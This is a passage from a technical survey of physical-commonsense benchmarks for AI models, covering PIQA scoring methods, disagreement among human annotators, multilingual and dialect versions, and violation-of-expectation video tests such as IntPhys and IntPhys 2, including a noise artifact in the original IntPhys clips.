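Strong models tend to do better when they see the answers together and choose a letter than when each answer is scored by likelihood. Gu and colleagues found this on PIQA and several other datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% by likelihood. Likelihood scoring doesn't let the model compare the answers, which an item like the one about the clocks requires. Weak models do worse with letters. In *Models Know Models Best* (2026), one model scored no more than 52% on PIQA with lettered choices but about 76% by likelihood. It evidently had some of the knowledge but could not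 use the letters.

This makes scores from different developers hard to compare. LLM Reference lists Tencent's Hy4 flash Base at 84.4%, almost 12 points below Baidu's model, but does not record how Tencent scored the answers. If Tencent scored them by likelihood, much of the gap may come from that difference in method.

PIQA no longer separates the strongest models. Baidu compares its model with three others, which score 95.0%, 95.2% and 93.6%, so three of the four are above the human baseline of 94.9%. On the development split, one percentage point is about 18 items, and an unknown number of items have doubtful answer keys. LLM Reference has no PIQA scores for the current Claude, GPT or Gemini models, but they could beat Baidu's result by at most four points.

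PIQA is still useful for small models. In *Byte Language Models* (2026), accuracy rises steadily from about 70% for models with 200 million parameters to 78–79% for those with 3 billion. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) still counts PIQA among four widely used commonsense benchmarks, and *Global PIQA* (2025) extends the idea to more than 100 languages.

### Is text alone too little to learn from?

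Bisk and colleagues built PIQA partly to support the view that "learning about the world from language alone, is limiting". They note that children categorise objects by their physical properties before they learn to speak, and that text leaves out much of what children learn this way. RoBERTa's trouble with "top" and "bottom" was consistent with this view. They think a model should learn about the world by interacting with it, then use language to communicate what it has learned.

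Hoffmann and colleagues came to a similar view by measuring how accuracy grew with model size. Across six models trained on the same data, zero-shot accuracy on PIQA rose from 62.6% with 44 million parameters to 80.5% with Gopher's 280 billion, or about 4.7 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the remaining 14.4 points would take about three more tenfold increases, to roughly 300 trillion parameters. Using regression, they estimated that it would take over 100 trillion. They suggested that training on images as well as text, or connecting models to the physical world in other ways, would be more efficient.

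Later models did not need to be nearly that large. Llama 3 8B slightly outscored Gopher with about one thirty-fifth of the parameters, although it was given five worked examples and Gopher had none. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes a language model that has 280 billion parameters, the same number as Gopher, but uses 14 billion for each token. The forecast failed because it assumed that only size would change, so it could not account for better training data or methods, or for a test format that suited stronger models.

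The claim that language is too limiting has not held up as a prediction about PIQA scores. Llama 3 70B learned from text and came within about three points of the human baseline. Bisk and colleagues had allowed that a model might match people by finding a large source of similar material and fine-tuning heavily on it, but wrote that this was "very much *not the point*". Their reservation only partly covers Llama 3 70B, which reached its score with five examples and no fine-tuning. But its training data may have included similar material or even PIQA items, and models can answer some PIQA items without reading the goal.

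The how-to prompt also makes PIQA a weak test of the claim. Bisk and colleagues worked around reporting bias by sending their workers to a website where people write about unusual uses of ordinary objects, so text about such uses is less scarce than text about why nobody can walk through a wall. High scores on PIQA are good evidence that a model can learn physical facts from text when people have a reason to write them down. They are much weaker evidence about facts that people never mention, and they don't show whether a model could get the straw through the strawberry.

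## Setting the right answer when people disagree

PIQA's answer key comes from people's judgement, so an item like the one about the clocks can have two defensible answers. Dataset builders can instead take the right answer from a simulation or from a recording of a real event.

Suppose a video stops just as a wine glass slides off a table, and the question is what happens next. Nearly everyone would say the glass breaks, so that is the right answer if the key is based on people's judgement. If the answer comes from a simulation, it depends on the values the builder chose for the table's height, the glass's strength and the floor's hardness. If it comes from a recording, the glass may land on a rug and survive. That item is fair only if viewers can see the rug before the video stops, because otherwise a system has to make the less sensible guess to get the point.

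A simulation can show what would have happened if something had been different, which a recording can't, but simulators handle colliding blocks much better than dough or wet cardboard. Neither helps much when the answer depends on what a word means or which of two workable methods is better. People can answer all of these questions, but they can be wrong, and they often disagree.

### What counts as a cause

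CLEVRER, the dataset of simulated collisions, includes questions about which event was responsible for another. A simulator stores every object's position and speed, but these don't determine responsibility. CLEVRER therefore counts event A as a cause of event B if A happened first and the two events share at least one object. *CLEVRER-Humans* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared this rule with people's judgements on 50 of the videos.

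People accepted only 62% of the pairs of events that the rule labelled as causal, while the rule covered 96% of the pairs that people accepted as causal. In one video, the rule labels a metal sphere as the cause of a rubber sphere leaving the scene, but the rubber sphere would have left anyway, and it hit a grey cube on its way out.

Mao and colleagues also tried a rule that makes more use of the simulator. It removes the objects involved in A but not in B, and counts A as a cause if B no longer happens. (Their printed definition has B still happening, which is presumably a mistake.) This rule found only 54% of the causes that people identified. One likely reason is that people call a collision a cause even when another object would have had the same effect a moment later. However, the published figures for this rule are inconsistent. Its overlap with CLEVRER's rule implies that it labelled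 about 20% more pairs as causal than CLEVRER's rule did, but its overlap with people's judgments implies that it labelled over 40% fewer.

They then built a new dataset with people's judgements as the answer key. Crowd workers watched 100 CLEVRER videos and filled in the gap in sentences such as "___ because the yellow cylinder collides with the purple square". This produced 1,724 descriptions of events, which Mao and colleagues used to train models that described events in more videos. Other workers threw out the wrong descriptions and rated how responsible one event was for another, from 1 ("not responsible at all") to 5 ("extremely responsible"). The key counts an event as a cause only if it was rated 4 or above, so it excludes events that people found "moderately responsible", which a lower cut-off could include.

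The result was 1,413 questions. People judged 84.5% of the answer options correctly, compared with 50.7% for always giving the most common answer. ALOE, a model that scored 98.5% on CLEVRER's own questions of this type, scored 54.0% without further training. That drop reflects more than the difference in causal judgement, because the workers' descriptions used 30 verbs and CLEVRER's used three. The human score is more informative about disagreement, because it shows that people misjudged about one option in six when marked against other people's answers.

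### How often people disagree

In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024), 244 crowd workers judged 2,000 sentences from ComVE, a dataset that pairs a sensible sentence with a less sensible one, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple". Five workers judged each sentence on its own as plausible or implausible. Kejriwal and colleagues then tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each level of agreement among the workers, and scored its answers against both the workers' majority judgment and ComVE's released answers.

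| Workers' votes | Sentences | ChatGPT, majority key (%) | ChatGPT, released key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1,249 | 95 | 95 |
| 4–1 | 497 | 90 | 86 |
| 3–2 | 254 | 70 | 76 |

The six-point difference in the last row means that the two keys disagree on at least six of those 100 sentences. Over the whole set, though, the choice of key barely changes the score. Weighting each row by its number of sentences gives about 90.6% with the majority key and 90.4% with the released one. The overall score also doesn't show how much worse ChatGPT did on the sentences that people disagreed about.

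Some of the disagreement probably comes from the change of format. ComVE's released answers mark which sentence of a pair is more plausible, but the workers saw one sentence at a time, and the less plausible sentence of a pair can still be plausible.

The audit also covered *TG-CSR* (Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues, 2023), in which six annotators answered questions about four situations, such as a camping trip. Two of its nine categories are physical objects and space, with questions like where to carry a water bottle on a hike. Kejriwal and colleagues scored each annotator against the majority of the other five. The scores were typically above 85%, so even careful annotators lost points for disagreeing with the majority.

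They separated two kinds of variation. Level noise arises when some people answer "yes" more readily than others, and it is the standard deviation (SD) of the annotators' average answers. Pattern noise arises when people disagree about particular items. With answers coded as 1 and 0, and *L*ⱼ as the set of answers to item *j*, their version of it is

$$PN = \mathrm{SD}\big(\mathrm{SD}(L_1), \ldots, \mathrm{SD}(L_m)\big)$$

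The inner SD is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.40 for a 4–1 split and 0.49 for a 3–2 split. The votes in the table above give a pattern noise of about 0.21. TG-CSR's true-or-false questions had pattern noise of 0.22 to 0.23 and level noise of only 0.02 to 0.05, so removing unusually strict or lenient annotators would reduce the disagreement only slightly. The formula has a serious weakness, which Kejriwal and colleagues acknowledge. If people split 3–2 on every item, the inner SDs would all be equal and pattern noise would be zero, so a dataset builder can learn more from a plain count of the splits.

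In three of the four situations, level noise was lower when annotators answered true or false than when they used a four-point scale. The largest drop was from 0.16 to 0.05.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, checked answer keys against people's ratings. They took 125 items from Social IQa, on social situations, and 125 from CommonsenseQA, on general knowledge. Five people rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and nobody rated more than one answer to the same question. In 22.4% of items, the answer with the highest average rating was not the one in the key. One question is how Ash feels after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. "Proud" had the highest average rating, 4.8, but the key has a different answer.

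This doesn't mean that 22.4% of the keys are wrong. When other annotators saw all the answers together, their majority choice matched the key in over 87% of items. Only five people rated each answer, so some mismatches must be due to chance. But Palta and colleagues read the mismatched items and found a real fault in most of them, usually an ambiguous question or an answer that didn't fit the question. They found no prominent fault in most of the other items they read.

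Faulty items can distort comparisons between people and models. On all the CommonsenseQA items, GPT-4 scored 84.3% and people scored 87.4%. Without the mismatched items, the scores were 92.0% and 92.6%, so most of the gap came from questions with doubtful answer keys. Finding such questions takes less work if a model flags them for people to review. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), a classifier built on GPT-4o mini flagged 18.4% of CommonsenseQA as possibly unclear, compared with 2.8% of MMLU, a set of exam questions.

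Palta and colleagues didn't test PIQA, and neither of their datasets is specifically about physical commonsense. The best evidence on physical matters comes from *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026). The study used 4,407 statements, of which 1,468 describe the physical world (for example, that you are likely to find a shirt in a closet). Each of 2,046 people in the United States rated 50 statements, giving about 23 ratings per statement. Participants said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would.

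Nguyen and colleagues combined the two answers into one score for each statement:

$$m = \sqrt{c \times a}, \qquad c = 2\,|d - 0.5|$$

Here *d* is the share of people who agree with the statement, and *a* is the share who correctly predict which side the majority takes. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 expected others to agree. That gives *c* = 0.73, *a* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.83.

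Statements about the physical world scored higher than those about social life, and facts scored about nine points higher than opinions. A physical dataset may therefore have a lower mismatch rate than Palta and colleagues found in their study, although nobody has measured the rate for PIQA.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how stable the scores were by repeatedly splitting the participants into two random halves and correlating the halves' scores. The correlation was only 0.60, but each half had 11 or 12 ratings per statement, so part of the difference is due to chance. The standard correction for halving a sample, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), gives a reliability of 0.75 for the full sample.

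They also gave the statements to 35 language models, mostly from 2024 or earlier, and treated each model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that agrees. The highest correlation with people was 0.43. Many models gave probabilities near 0 or 1 even where people were divided. When each model counted as a single respondent, 25 of the 35 did worse than the median person at agreeing with the majority and predicting its view.

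### A hundred items in each of 136 language varieties

All three studies used English items, and the raters in the last two lived in the United States, so agreement among the raters is weak evidence about what people elsewhere would say. More than 350 contributors from over 65 countries built *Global PIQA* to cover other languages and ways of life. Most were language technology researchers, who worked in 146 groups and received co-authorship instead of pay.

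The organisers asked each group for at least 100 items in PIQA's format, each checked by a native speaker. The right answer had to depend on the physical properties of objects and be one that an average native speaker would probably know. Many submissions were not strictly about physical commonsense, so the organisers widened the scope to include time, local customs and basic knowledge of the world. A score on this dataset therefore measures knowledge of these topics as well as physical commonsense.

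Most groups (128) wrote their items without help from language models. Another 16 had a model write first drafts, and two of these reported keeping 14.6% and 22.0% of them. At those rates, people have to read about five to seven drafts for every usable item. A group working in Tamil tried drafts from leading models and found them "consistently inadequate". Other groups drew on recipe blogs and how-to books, and one read its items aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural.

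This produced 29,100 items. Where they had enough items, the organisers removed near-duplicates and items whose two answers differed greatly in length. They then chose exactly 100 for each of 136 language varieties, giving priority to items tied to a particular culture, which make up 59.9% of the final set. In a last check, contributors changed 7.3% of the items in the original language.

Languages are hard to compare when each has different items, so the organisers also built a parallel set. Two native English speakers wrote 109 questions with four answers each and as few local references as possible. Google's Gemini models translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations. Six questions failed at this stage, including one about whether sugar melts or dissolves, since at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. The other 103 questions are available in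 131 varieties, except that Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, has 101 because it has no words for north, south, east or west. Urhobo, also from Nigeria, has colour words only for red, white and black, so the translator borrowed words for blue and yellow.

Gemma 4 31B, the best openly available model tested, averaged 82.4% on the parallel set, with 88.1% for European languages and 60.5% for Sub-Saharan African ones. The questions are the same in every language, so most of this gap must come from the model's trouble with languages such as Idoma rather than a lack of physical knowledge.

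The organisers also list the languages in which even the best model, open or closed, did poorly. Random guessing would score 25% on the parallel set and 50% on the local items.

| Language | Best score, parallel set (%) | Best score, local items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau Malagasy | 95 | 76 |
| Lingala | 92 | 72 |
| Urhobo | 66 | 89 |
| Isoko | 60 | 96 |
| Idoma | 37 | 75 |
| Ekpeye | 33 | 65 |

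In Ekpeye, the best model was barely above chance on the parallel set. This fits with Ekpeye having needed more correction during translation than any other language. In Lingala and Plateau Malagasy, by contrast, models understood the language well enough to answer the translated questions but did worse on the local ones, even though the local ones are easier to guess. The models may lack local knowledge, or the groups working in those languages may have written harder items. With 100 items, a score of 72% also has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

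Some closed models averaged over 90% on both sets. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors.

### Basque and its western dialect

Language can affect scores even within one country. Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2026), in *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects*, translated 356 five-sentence stories from Italian into standard Basque and adapted names and other local details. In one story, George fills a glass with water, puts it in the microwave and turns it on, and the water gets hot. In one implausible version the water gets cold, and in another George puts the glass in the microwave before filling it.

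The second version shows that these answer keys also depend on judgement, since pouring water into a glass already in a microwave is odd but possible. Models did worse on stories with swapped sentences than on those with a replaced sentence, possibly in part because of doubtful answer keys.

A model first had to say whether each story was plausible. For implausible stories, it then had to find the conflicting sentences and name the physical state involved, such as temperature. Bengoetxea and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with Latxa 70B, which had extra training in Basque, on versions of the stories in standard Basque and the western dialect.

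| Model and task | Standard Basque (%) | Western dialect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, plausible or not | 84.8 | 74.2 |
| Latxa, plausible or not | 81.5 | 80.3 |
| Llama, all three steps right | 26.8 | 17.6 |
| Latxa, all three steps right | 30.5 | 28.0 |

Llama misjudged 38 more stories in the dialect, and Latxa only four more. Of the 356 stories, 239 are implausible, so a system that called every story implausible would score 67.1%. Llama's 74.2% is only seven points higher.

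Bengoetxea and colleagues conclude that training in the target language makes a model more robust to dialect. However, they used a Latxa model to write the dialect version, and a linguist who checked the text found a few invented words, such as "totame" for tomato. Latxa may have done better partly because the text was the kind of Basque that Latxa models write. A version written by speakers of the dialect would settle this.

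### Dropping disputed items or recording the spread

One response to disagreement is to keep only items that everyone answers the same way. Scores are then easy to interpret, because a wrong answer is unlikely to be a matter of opinion. Builders can prevent much of the disagreement when the items are written. For TRIP (*Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics*), the English dataset behind the Italian stories, Storks, Gao and colleagues (2021) told workers to describe concrete household actions and avoid mental ones such as thinking or liking. A second annotator then marked the conflicting sentences in 100 implausible stories. Agreement with the original labels was 0.929 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

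Filtering items after they have been written costs more. Keeping only the unanimous sentences would remove 38% of the ComVE sample. It would also remove many borderline cases and, as with PIQA's agreement filter, raise the human baseline. Nor does a unanimous vote among five people show that everyone agrees. If 80% of people would call a sentence plausible, five random workers will all give the same answer about a third of the time:

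$$0.8^5 + 0.2^5 \approx 0.33$$

The alternative is to record the distribution of people's judgements and test whether a model reproduces it. Nguyen and colleagues argue for this because setting a single right answer treats human common sense as uniform. A model that matches the answer key may only be matching the judgement of the person who designed it. Recording the distribution also keeps disputed items in the dataset and identifies them.

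However, it takes many more ratings. With 23 raters, a share of 80% has a standard error of about eight points, and halving that would take 92 raters. Palta and colleagues found even five ratings per answer too expensive for a whole dataset. For PIQA's test split, five per answer would mean about 30,000 ratings. The spread also reflects carelessness and misreading as well as real differences of opinion.

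A key that recorded the students' predictions for the ball leaving the spiral tube would also require a model to give the wrong path a probability of about 50% to score well. When a physical answer can be checked, a recording or an experiment should decide it, regardless of how people vote. The case for recording the spread of answers is much stronger for questions like who caused a collision, where people's judgement is what is being tested.

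Most builders can combine approaches within a dataset. If they collect five judgements per item, they can publish all five and report accuracy separately for unanimous and disputed items. Santos and colleagues, for example, published the labels from all six of their annotators. Builders should also say who the raters were, since the question about melting and dissolving sugar passed review by two native English speakers before it failed in translation.

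## Testing expectations with possible and impossible videos

Violation of expectation, the looking-time test from infant research, works with babies because it needs no language. An infant might see a toy go behind a screen, which then lifts to reveal either the toy or nothing. If infants look longer when the toy is gone, psychologists infer that they expected it to be there. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* that babies under one reliably show this kind of knowledge.

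The method also suits AI models that process video but have no language. *IntPhys* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) used a game engine to make matched videos of possible and impossible events, and required a system to score how plausible each one was. The dataset has 12,960 test clips. According to *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (Riochet, Sivic and colleagues, 2020), half of the impossible events happen in plain sight, and all 15,000 training videos show possible events. Melnik and colleagues explain that impossible events are left out of training because a model might otherwise learn to spot them by some statistical feature unrelated to physics.

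*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a more realistic successor to IntPhys, based on four principles from infant research. The scenes below are simplified examples.

| Principle | What people expect | An impossible scene |
|---|---|---|
| Permanence | Objects still exist when out of sight | A camera turns away from a ball in a box, and when it turns back the box is empty |
| Immutability | Objects keep their shape and structure | The camera turns back and the ball has become a cube |
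| Continuity | Objects move smoothly, without jumps | A ball rolls behind one screen and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap |
| Solidity | Objects take up space and cannot pass through each other | A ball rolls through a brick |

### One ball, four videos

Both datasets group their videos in fours. In one IntPhys 2 scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick on it.

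| | Ball keeps to its path | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| No brick | Possible | Impossible |
| Brick in the way | Impossible | Possible |

The same path is possible without the brick and impossible with it. A model that used only the ball's path would give the same answer for both videos in a column and get one wrong. A model that used only the brick would likewise get one video wrong in each row. Both would score 50%, so a model has to relate the path to the brick to score higher.

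Every scene in IntPhys 2 also includes an occlusion, which temporarily hides an object from view. In some scenes, a cup rotates or a sheet of fabric rises in front of the object. In others, the camera moves away and comes back.

### Calculating surprise

Computers don't look longer at things, so researchers use prediction error as a stand-in. Much of this work uses V-JEPA, a family of models from Meta that learn by predicting missing parts of ordinary videos. V-JEPA does not predict the pixels. It predicts a representation, which is a list of numbers that summarises what a part of the video contains. Evaluators get a surprise score from such a model in four steps:

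1. They cut the video into short overlapping windows, typically of 16 to 32 frames.
2. In each window, they give the model the first few frames, and it predicts the representation of the rest.
3. They compute the representation of the real frames and measure how far the prediction is from it.
4. They average these errors over all the windows, or take the largest.

With averaging, the score for a video *v* with *W* windows, and the comparison within a pair, are

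$$E(v) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W} \operatorname{mean}\,|\hat{z}_w - z_w|, \qquad S = E(v_{\text{impossible}}) - E(v_{\text{possible}})$$

Here *ẑ* is the predicted representation and *z* is the real one. The model gets the pair right if *S* is above zero.

The comparison within a pair matters because some scenes are harder to predict than others. The figures below are invented.

| Scene | Possible video | Impossible video | *S* |
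|---|---|---|---|
| Bare floor | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.03 |
| Leaves blowing past the camera | 0.41 | 0.44 | +0.03 |

The model gets both pairs right. But if it had to judge each video alone, no cut-off score would separate the possible videos from the impossible ones, because the possible video with leaves scores higher than the impossible one without them. Bordes and colleagues found that models that did slightly better than guessing on pairs lost most of that advantage on single videos.

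Bordes and colleagues asked multimodal models, which take video and text as input, whether each video was plausible. The prompt explained that the video came from a simulator and that the model should judge the events, not the quality of the simulation. As with written multiple-choice questions, the required form of the answer affected the score. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when it answered "yes" or "no" than when it answered with a digit, and Qwen 2.5-VL could not follow the instruction to use a digit. Most of the models also did worse when they received more frames. The models saw one video at a time, so they had no matching video to compare it with.

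### Scores on IntPhys 2

IntPhys 2 has 1,416 videos in three splits. The debug split has 60 videos, made by rendering five simple scenes three times each, so that researchers can check whether a drifting cloud changes a model's answer. The main split has 1,012 videos at three levels of difficulty. The other 344 videos are held out and their answers are private, so researchers have to submit predictions to Meta FAIR's leaderboard to get a score.

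Three people rated each video from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible), after watching ten plausible videos to get used to the simulator. The human score is the majority vote on single videos, whereas the scores for the V-JEPA models and Cosmos come from pairs.

| | Original IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main (%) | IntPhys 2, held out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.30 | 53.75 | 54.65 |
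| V-JEPA 2 | 87.22 | 57.51 | 56.40 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.42 | 49.41 | 48.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.39 | 55.63 | 56.10 |
| GPT-4o | | 53.75 | 53.19 |
| People | | 96.44 | 92.44 |

The main split has 506 pairs, so a model that guessed would score between about 46% and 54% 95% of the time. V-JEPA scored 53.75%, which is within that range. V-JEPA 2 scored above it, at 57.51%, but Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. When Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues chose the settings on the debug split instead, V-JEPA 2 scored 53.8% (*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, 2026).

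Different training videos have not helped so far. Su and colleagues trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%. Su and colleagues conclude that visual data alone may not be enough. They may be right, but the test can't show which kind of training video is better when every model scores close to chance.

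Multimodal models have since improved considerably. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite scores of 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Google's Gemini-4 Argon, both for judging videos one at a time. The scores come from a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the organisation tests all the models itself, so the two scores should be comparable. GPT-6 Astra's score is about 24 points above GPT-4o's 2025 score and about 19 points below that of people.

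Models that work by prediction have made little progress over the same period. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns the changes in a video into a sequence of symbols and predicts the sequence. The model scored 56.34% by choosing the video in each pair that it rated more likely.

### A giveaway in the original IntPhys

V-JEPA's score of 98.30% looked like strong evidence. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), who reported it as 98% in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, noted that V-JEPA had not been trained on the task. They also found that a model trained on only a week of video did better than chance.

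Villar-Corrales and colleagues later found a flaw in the IntPhys test videos. An impossible clip in which one object turns into two behind a screen is the beginning of one possible clip joined to the end of another. The game engine adds faint noise to each clip, and the noise changes at the join by only one or two grey levels out of 255. A viewer is unlikely to notice this change, but a program can detect it.

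To show this, they wrote a detector that finds the first frame where the two clips of a pair differ and picks the clip whose background changes more at that point. It has no model of objects or motion, but it was right on 99.8% of the 6,480 pairs. In the 12 remaining pairs, the two clips are either identical or differ only in their last four frames.

They then repaired the dataset by copying pixels from the possible clip into the impossible one wherever corresponding pixels were within three grey levels of each other. This removed the change in noise without altering the physical event.

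| | Original IntPhys (%) | Repaired IntPhys (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AVJ-WM, the team's own prediction model | 99.4 | 70.8 |
| V-JEPA 2, same size as above | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 92.4 | 64.6 |

Scores of 65% to 71% on this many pairs are far above guessing, so the models pick up something about the events. But much of their earlier success probably came from the noise. Villar-Corrales and colleagues don't report a score for the original V-JEPA on the repaired clips, so it is unclear how much of its 98.30% depended on the noise. The finding about a week of video also needs checking if it relies on the original clips. The fall from 98.30% to 53.75% can't be attributed entirely to the more complex scenes of IntPhys 2.

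A recent result on IntPhys 2 calls for a similar check. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) used four models trained only on still images. They had each model turn every frame into a list of numbers, measured how unevenly the numbers changed over time, and labelled the more uneven video in each pair impossible. These labels were right 93.3% of the time. They describe the link between unevenness and impossibility as purely statistical and don't argue that the image models represent physics.

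The result is odd because the four-video design should prevent it. The ball can suddenly change course only if the brick is there, so a model that judges the videos by the unevenness of the ball's path should score 50%. The image models must be responding to something else, which could be the violation or a trace of how Bordes and colleagues made the videos. Running the noise detector on IntPhys 2 would be an easy way to test for one such trace.

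### Where in the video the surprise occurs

Averaging the error over the whole video can hide where it came from. When Su and colleagues plotted surprise frame by frame for two IntPhys 2 pairs, the curves for the possible and impossible videos were nearly the same. A model could therefore get a pair right because of a small difference in the background.

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured surprise only where and when the violation occurs. They found the first frame in which the object looks different in the possible and impossible videos, and marked the area where its outlines differ from that frame on. Their localised score uses only the prediction error in that area. They cite a similar lesson from infant research, where looking at a particular region can reveal a reaction that total looking time does not.

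They tried this on 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, another set of possible and impossible videos, using a V-JEPA model early in its training on video from children's head cameras.

| | Localised score right | Localised score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-video score right | 47 | 19 |
| Whole-video score wrong | 24 | 60 |

The two scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. However, the model did no better than guessing by either score, getting 44% of pairs right by the whole-video score and 47% by the localised one. By the end of training, the two scores disagreed on only about 11% of pairs.

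Results for individual principles are more troubling. On continuity, a model trained on the same children's videos that Su and colleagues used got about 80% with the whole-video score but only 54% with the localised one, so most of its apparent success must have come from elsewhere in the scene. The original V-JEPA did better with the localised score, rising from about 68% to 73%.

Localised scoring can also mislead. In one pair from the original IntPhys, three of the four models had a larger error at the site of the violation for the possible video than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest that this happened because only the possible video had a moving object there. Empty space is easier to predict than a moving ball, so an object that wrongly vanishes can lower the error. Balancing disappearances with sudden appearances in a dataset keeps this effect from raising the overall score,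 but the effect can still hide what a model expects. Dataset builders can help by publishing the place and time of each violation along with the answer key.

### Memory for hidden objects

A model might have learned that objects persist and still fail because it has lost track of one. Occlusions in IntPhys 2 tend to be longer than in earlier datasets, so a prediction model that handles 16 frames at a time may no longer have any frames showing the hidden object when the occlusion ends. Evaluators can spread the 16 frames over a longer stretch of video, but this makes the motion jerkier and harder to predict. Bordes and colleagues suggest that memory may be a notable reason for the low scores.

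Limited memory is probably not the only problem. InfLevel also has long occlusions, and *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) describes it as harder than the original IntPhys because a system has to track objects for longer and in more cluttered scenes. In Villar-Corrales and colleagues' tests, V-JEPA 2.1 scored 80.6% on InfLevel's continuity pairs, but 50.7% on solidity and 50.5% on gravity. Long occlusions evidently didn't stop the model from using what it had seen earlier in the continuity scenes. Unless the other scenes demand much more memory, the model also lacks the right expectations about solid objects and falling ones.

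IntPhys 2 can't show whether a model fails because of memory or physics, since all its events involve an occlusion. A builder could separate the two by rendering each violation several times, once in plain sight and then behind screens that stay up for longer and longer. If a model fails even when the violation is in plain sight, memory isn't the cause.

### Training a probe on the model's representations

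A model with a low surprise score may still contain the relevant information. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) looked for this information with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal representations while the model is left unchanged. If a probe can tell possible videos from impossible ones, the representations contain information that separates them.

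Their simplest probe, a linear one, computed a weighted sum of the representation's numbers, averaged over the whole video. Their most powerful probe, an attentive one, could also learn which moments and places in the video to compare. They counted a scene as correct only if both possible videos ranked above both impossible ones. There are six ways to choose the top two of four videos, so guessing gets 16.7% of scenes right.

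| Model | Linear probe (%) | Attentive probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 |
| LTX-Video, a video generator | 49.7 | 48.4 |

All of these figures are far above 16.7%, even though V-JEPA's surprise scores on the same dataset are close to chance. The figures are rough because they come from the best layer of each model, and because V-JEPA 2's attentive result had a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three training runs. V-JEPA scored higher still, 95.0%, on a question-answering dataset of near-identical clips.

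Punzo and colleagues note that a probe shows what someone can extract from a model, not what the model uses. V-JEPA may represent both the brick and the ball's path without relating them when it predicts the next frames. In that case, the probe learned to relate them from labelled examples.

Those labelled examples also bring back the risk that Riochet and colleagues avoided by training only on possible videos. A probe trained on impossible videos can learn any trace that distinguishes them from possible ones. Punzo and colleagues trained one probe on random labels as a control, but this doesn't rule out such a trace, because a trace that correlates with the real labels wouldn't help predict random ones. Probe results are therefore weak evidence that a model has expectations, though they are a good reason to look for a better way of testing for them.

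### Matching sights with sounds

Villar-Corrales and colleagues also built IntPhys-X, in which a system has to combine sight and sound. In a typical item, the system receives audio of two drum strikes and has to choose between a video with two strikes and one with three. Both videos look normal, so the system needs both the sound and the videos to find the answer. Other items test timing, size, material and the direction a sound comes from, and guessing scores 50% on all of them.

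The table compares people, Gemini-4 Argon and JEP-AV, the team's model for sound and video. JEP-AV picks the option whose representation is closest to that of the sound or video in the question.

| Items | People (%) | JEP-AV (%) | Gemini-4 Argon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing, simulated | 95.0 | 83.7 | 55.2 |
| Timing, real recordings | 94.5 | 78.4 | 76.2 |
| Material, simulated | 96.6 | 45.5 | 58.5 |
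| Material, real recordings | 93.5 | 66.6 | 79.0 |
| Direction, simulated | 94.5 | 50.0 | 49.9 |

Gemini's score on material is 20 points lower for simulated recordings than for real ones. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suspect that it recognises familiar objects and associates them with their usual sounds. In the simulated clips only the material changes, so recognising the object doesn't help.

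Its low score on simulated timing may simply be due to a low frame rate. Some of the models receive only a few frames per second, and people's scores on these items fell from 95.0% to 72.1% when they watched at about two frames per second. The frame rate can't explain the errors on material, where people did almost as well at the lower rate.

Harder items first show which sound goes with which action, then play a series of sounds and ask for the outcome. In one set, the sounds represent characters' moves around a grid. Gemini scored 60.9%, and 75.7% when the prompt hinted that counting the sounds was enough. In another set, the sounds represent swaps between three cups, one of which hides a ball. Counting doesn't help because the order of the swaps matters. People found the ball 84.4% of the time, but no model did better than guessing.

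## Using human ratings to judge generated video

A written prompt has no single correct video, so researchers have to judge a generated video's physics by asking people, using a program that imitates human raters, or comparing the video with a real recording.

### From a prompt to a rating

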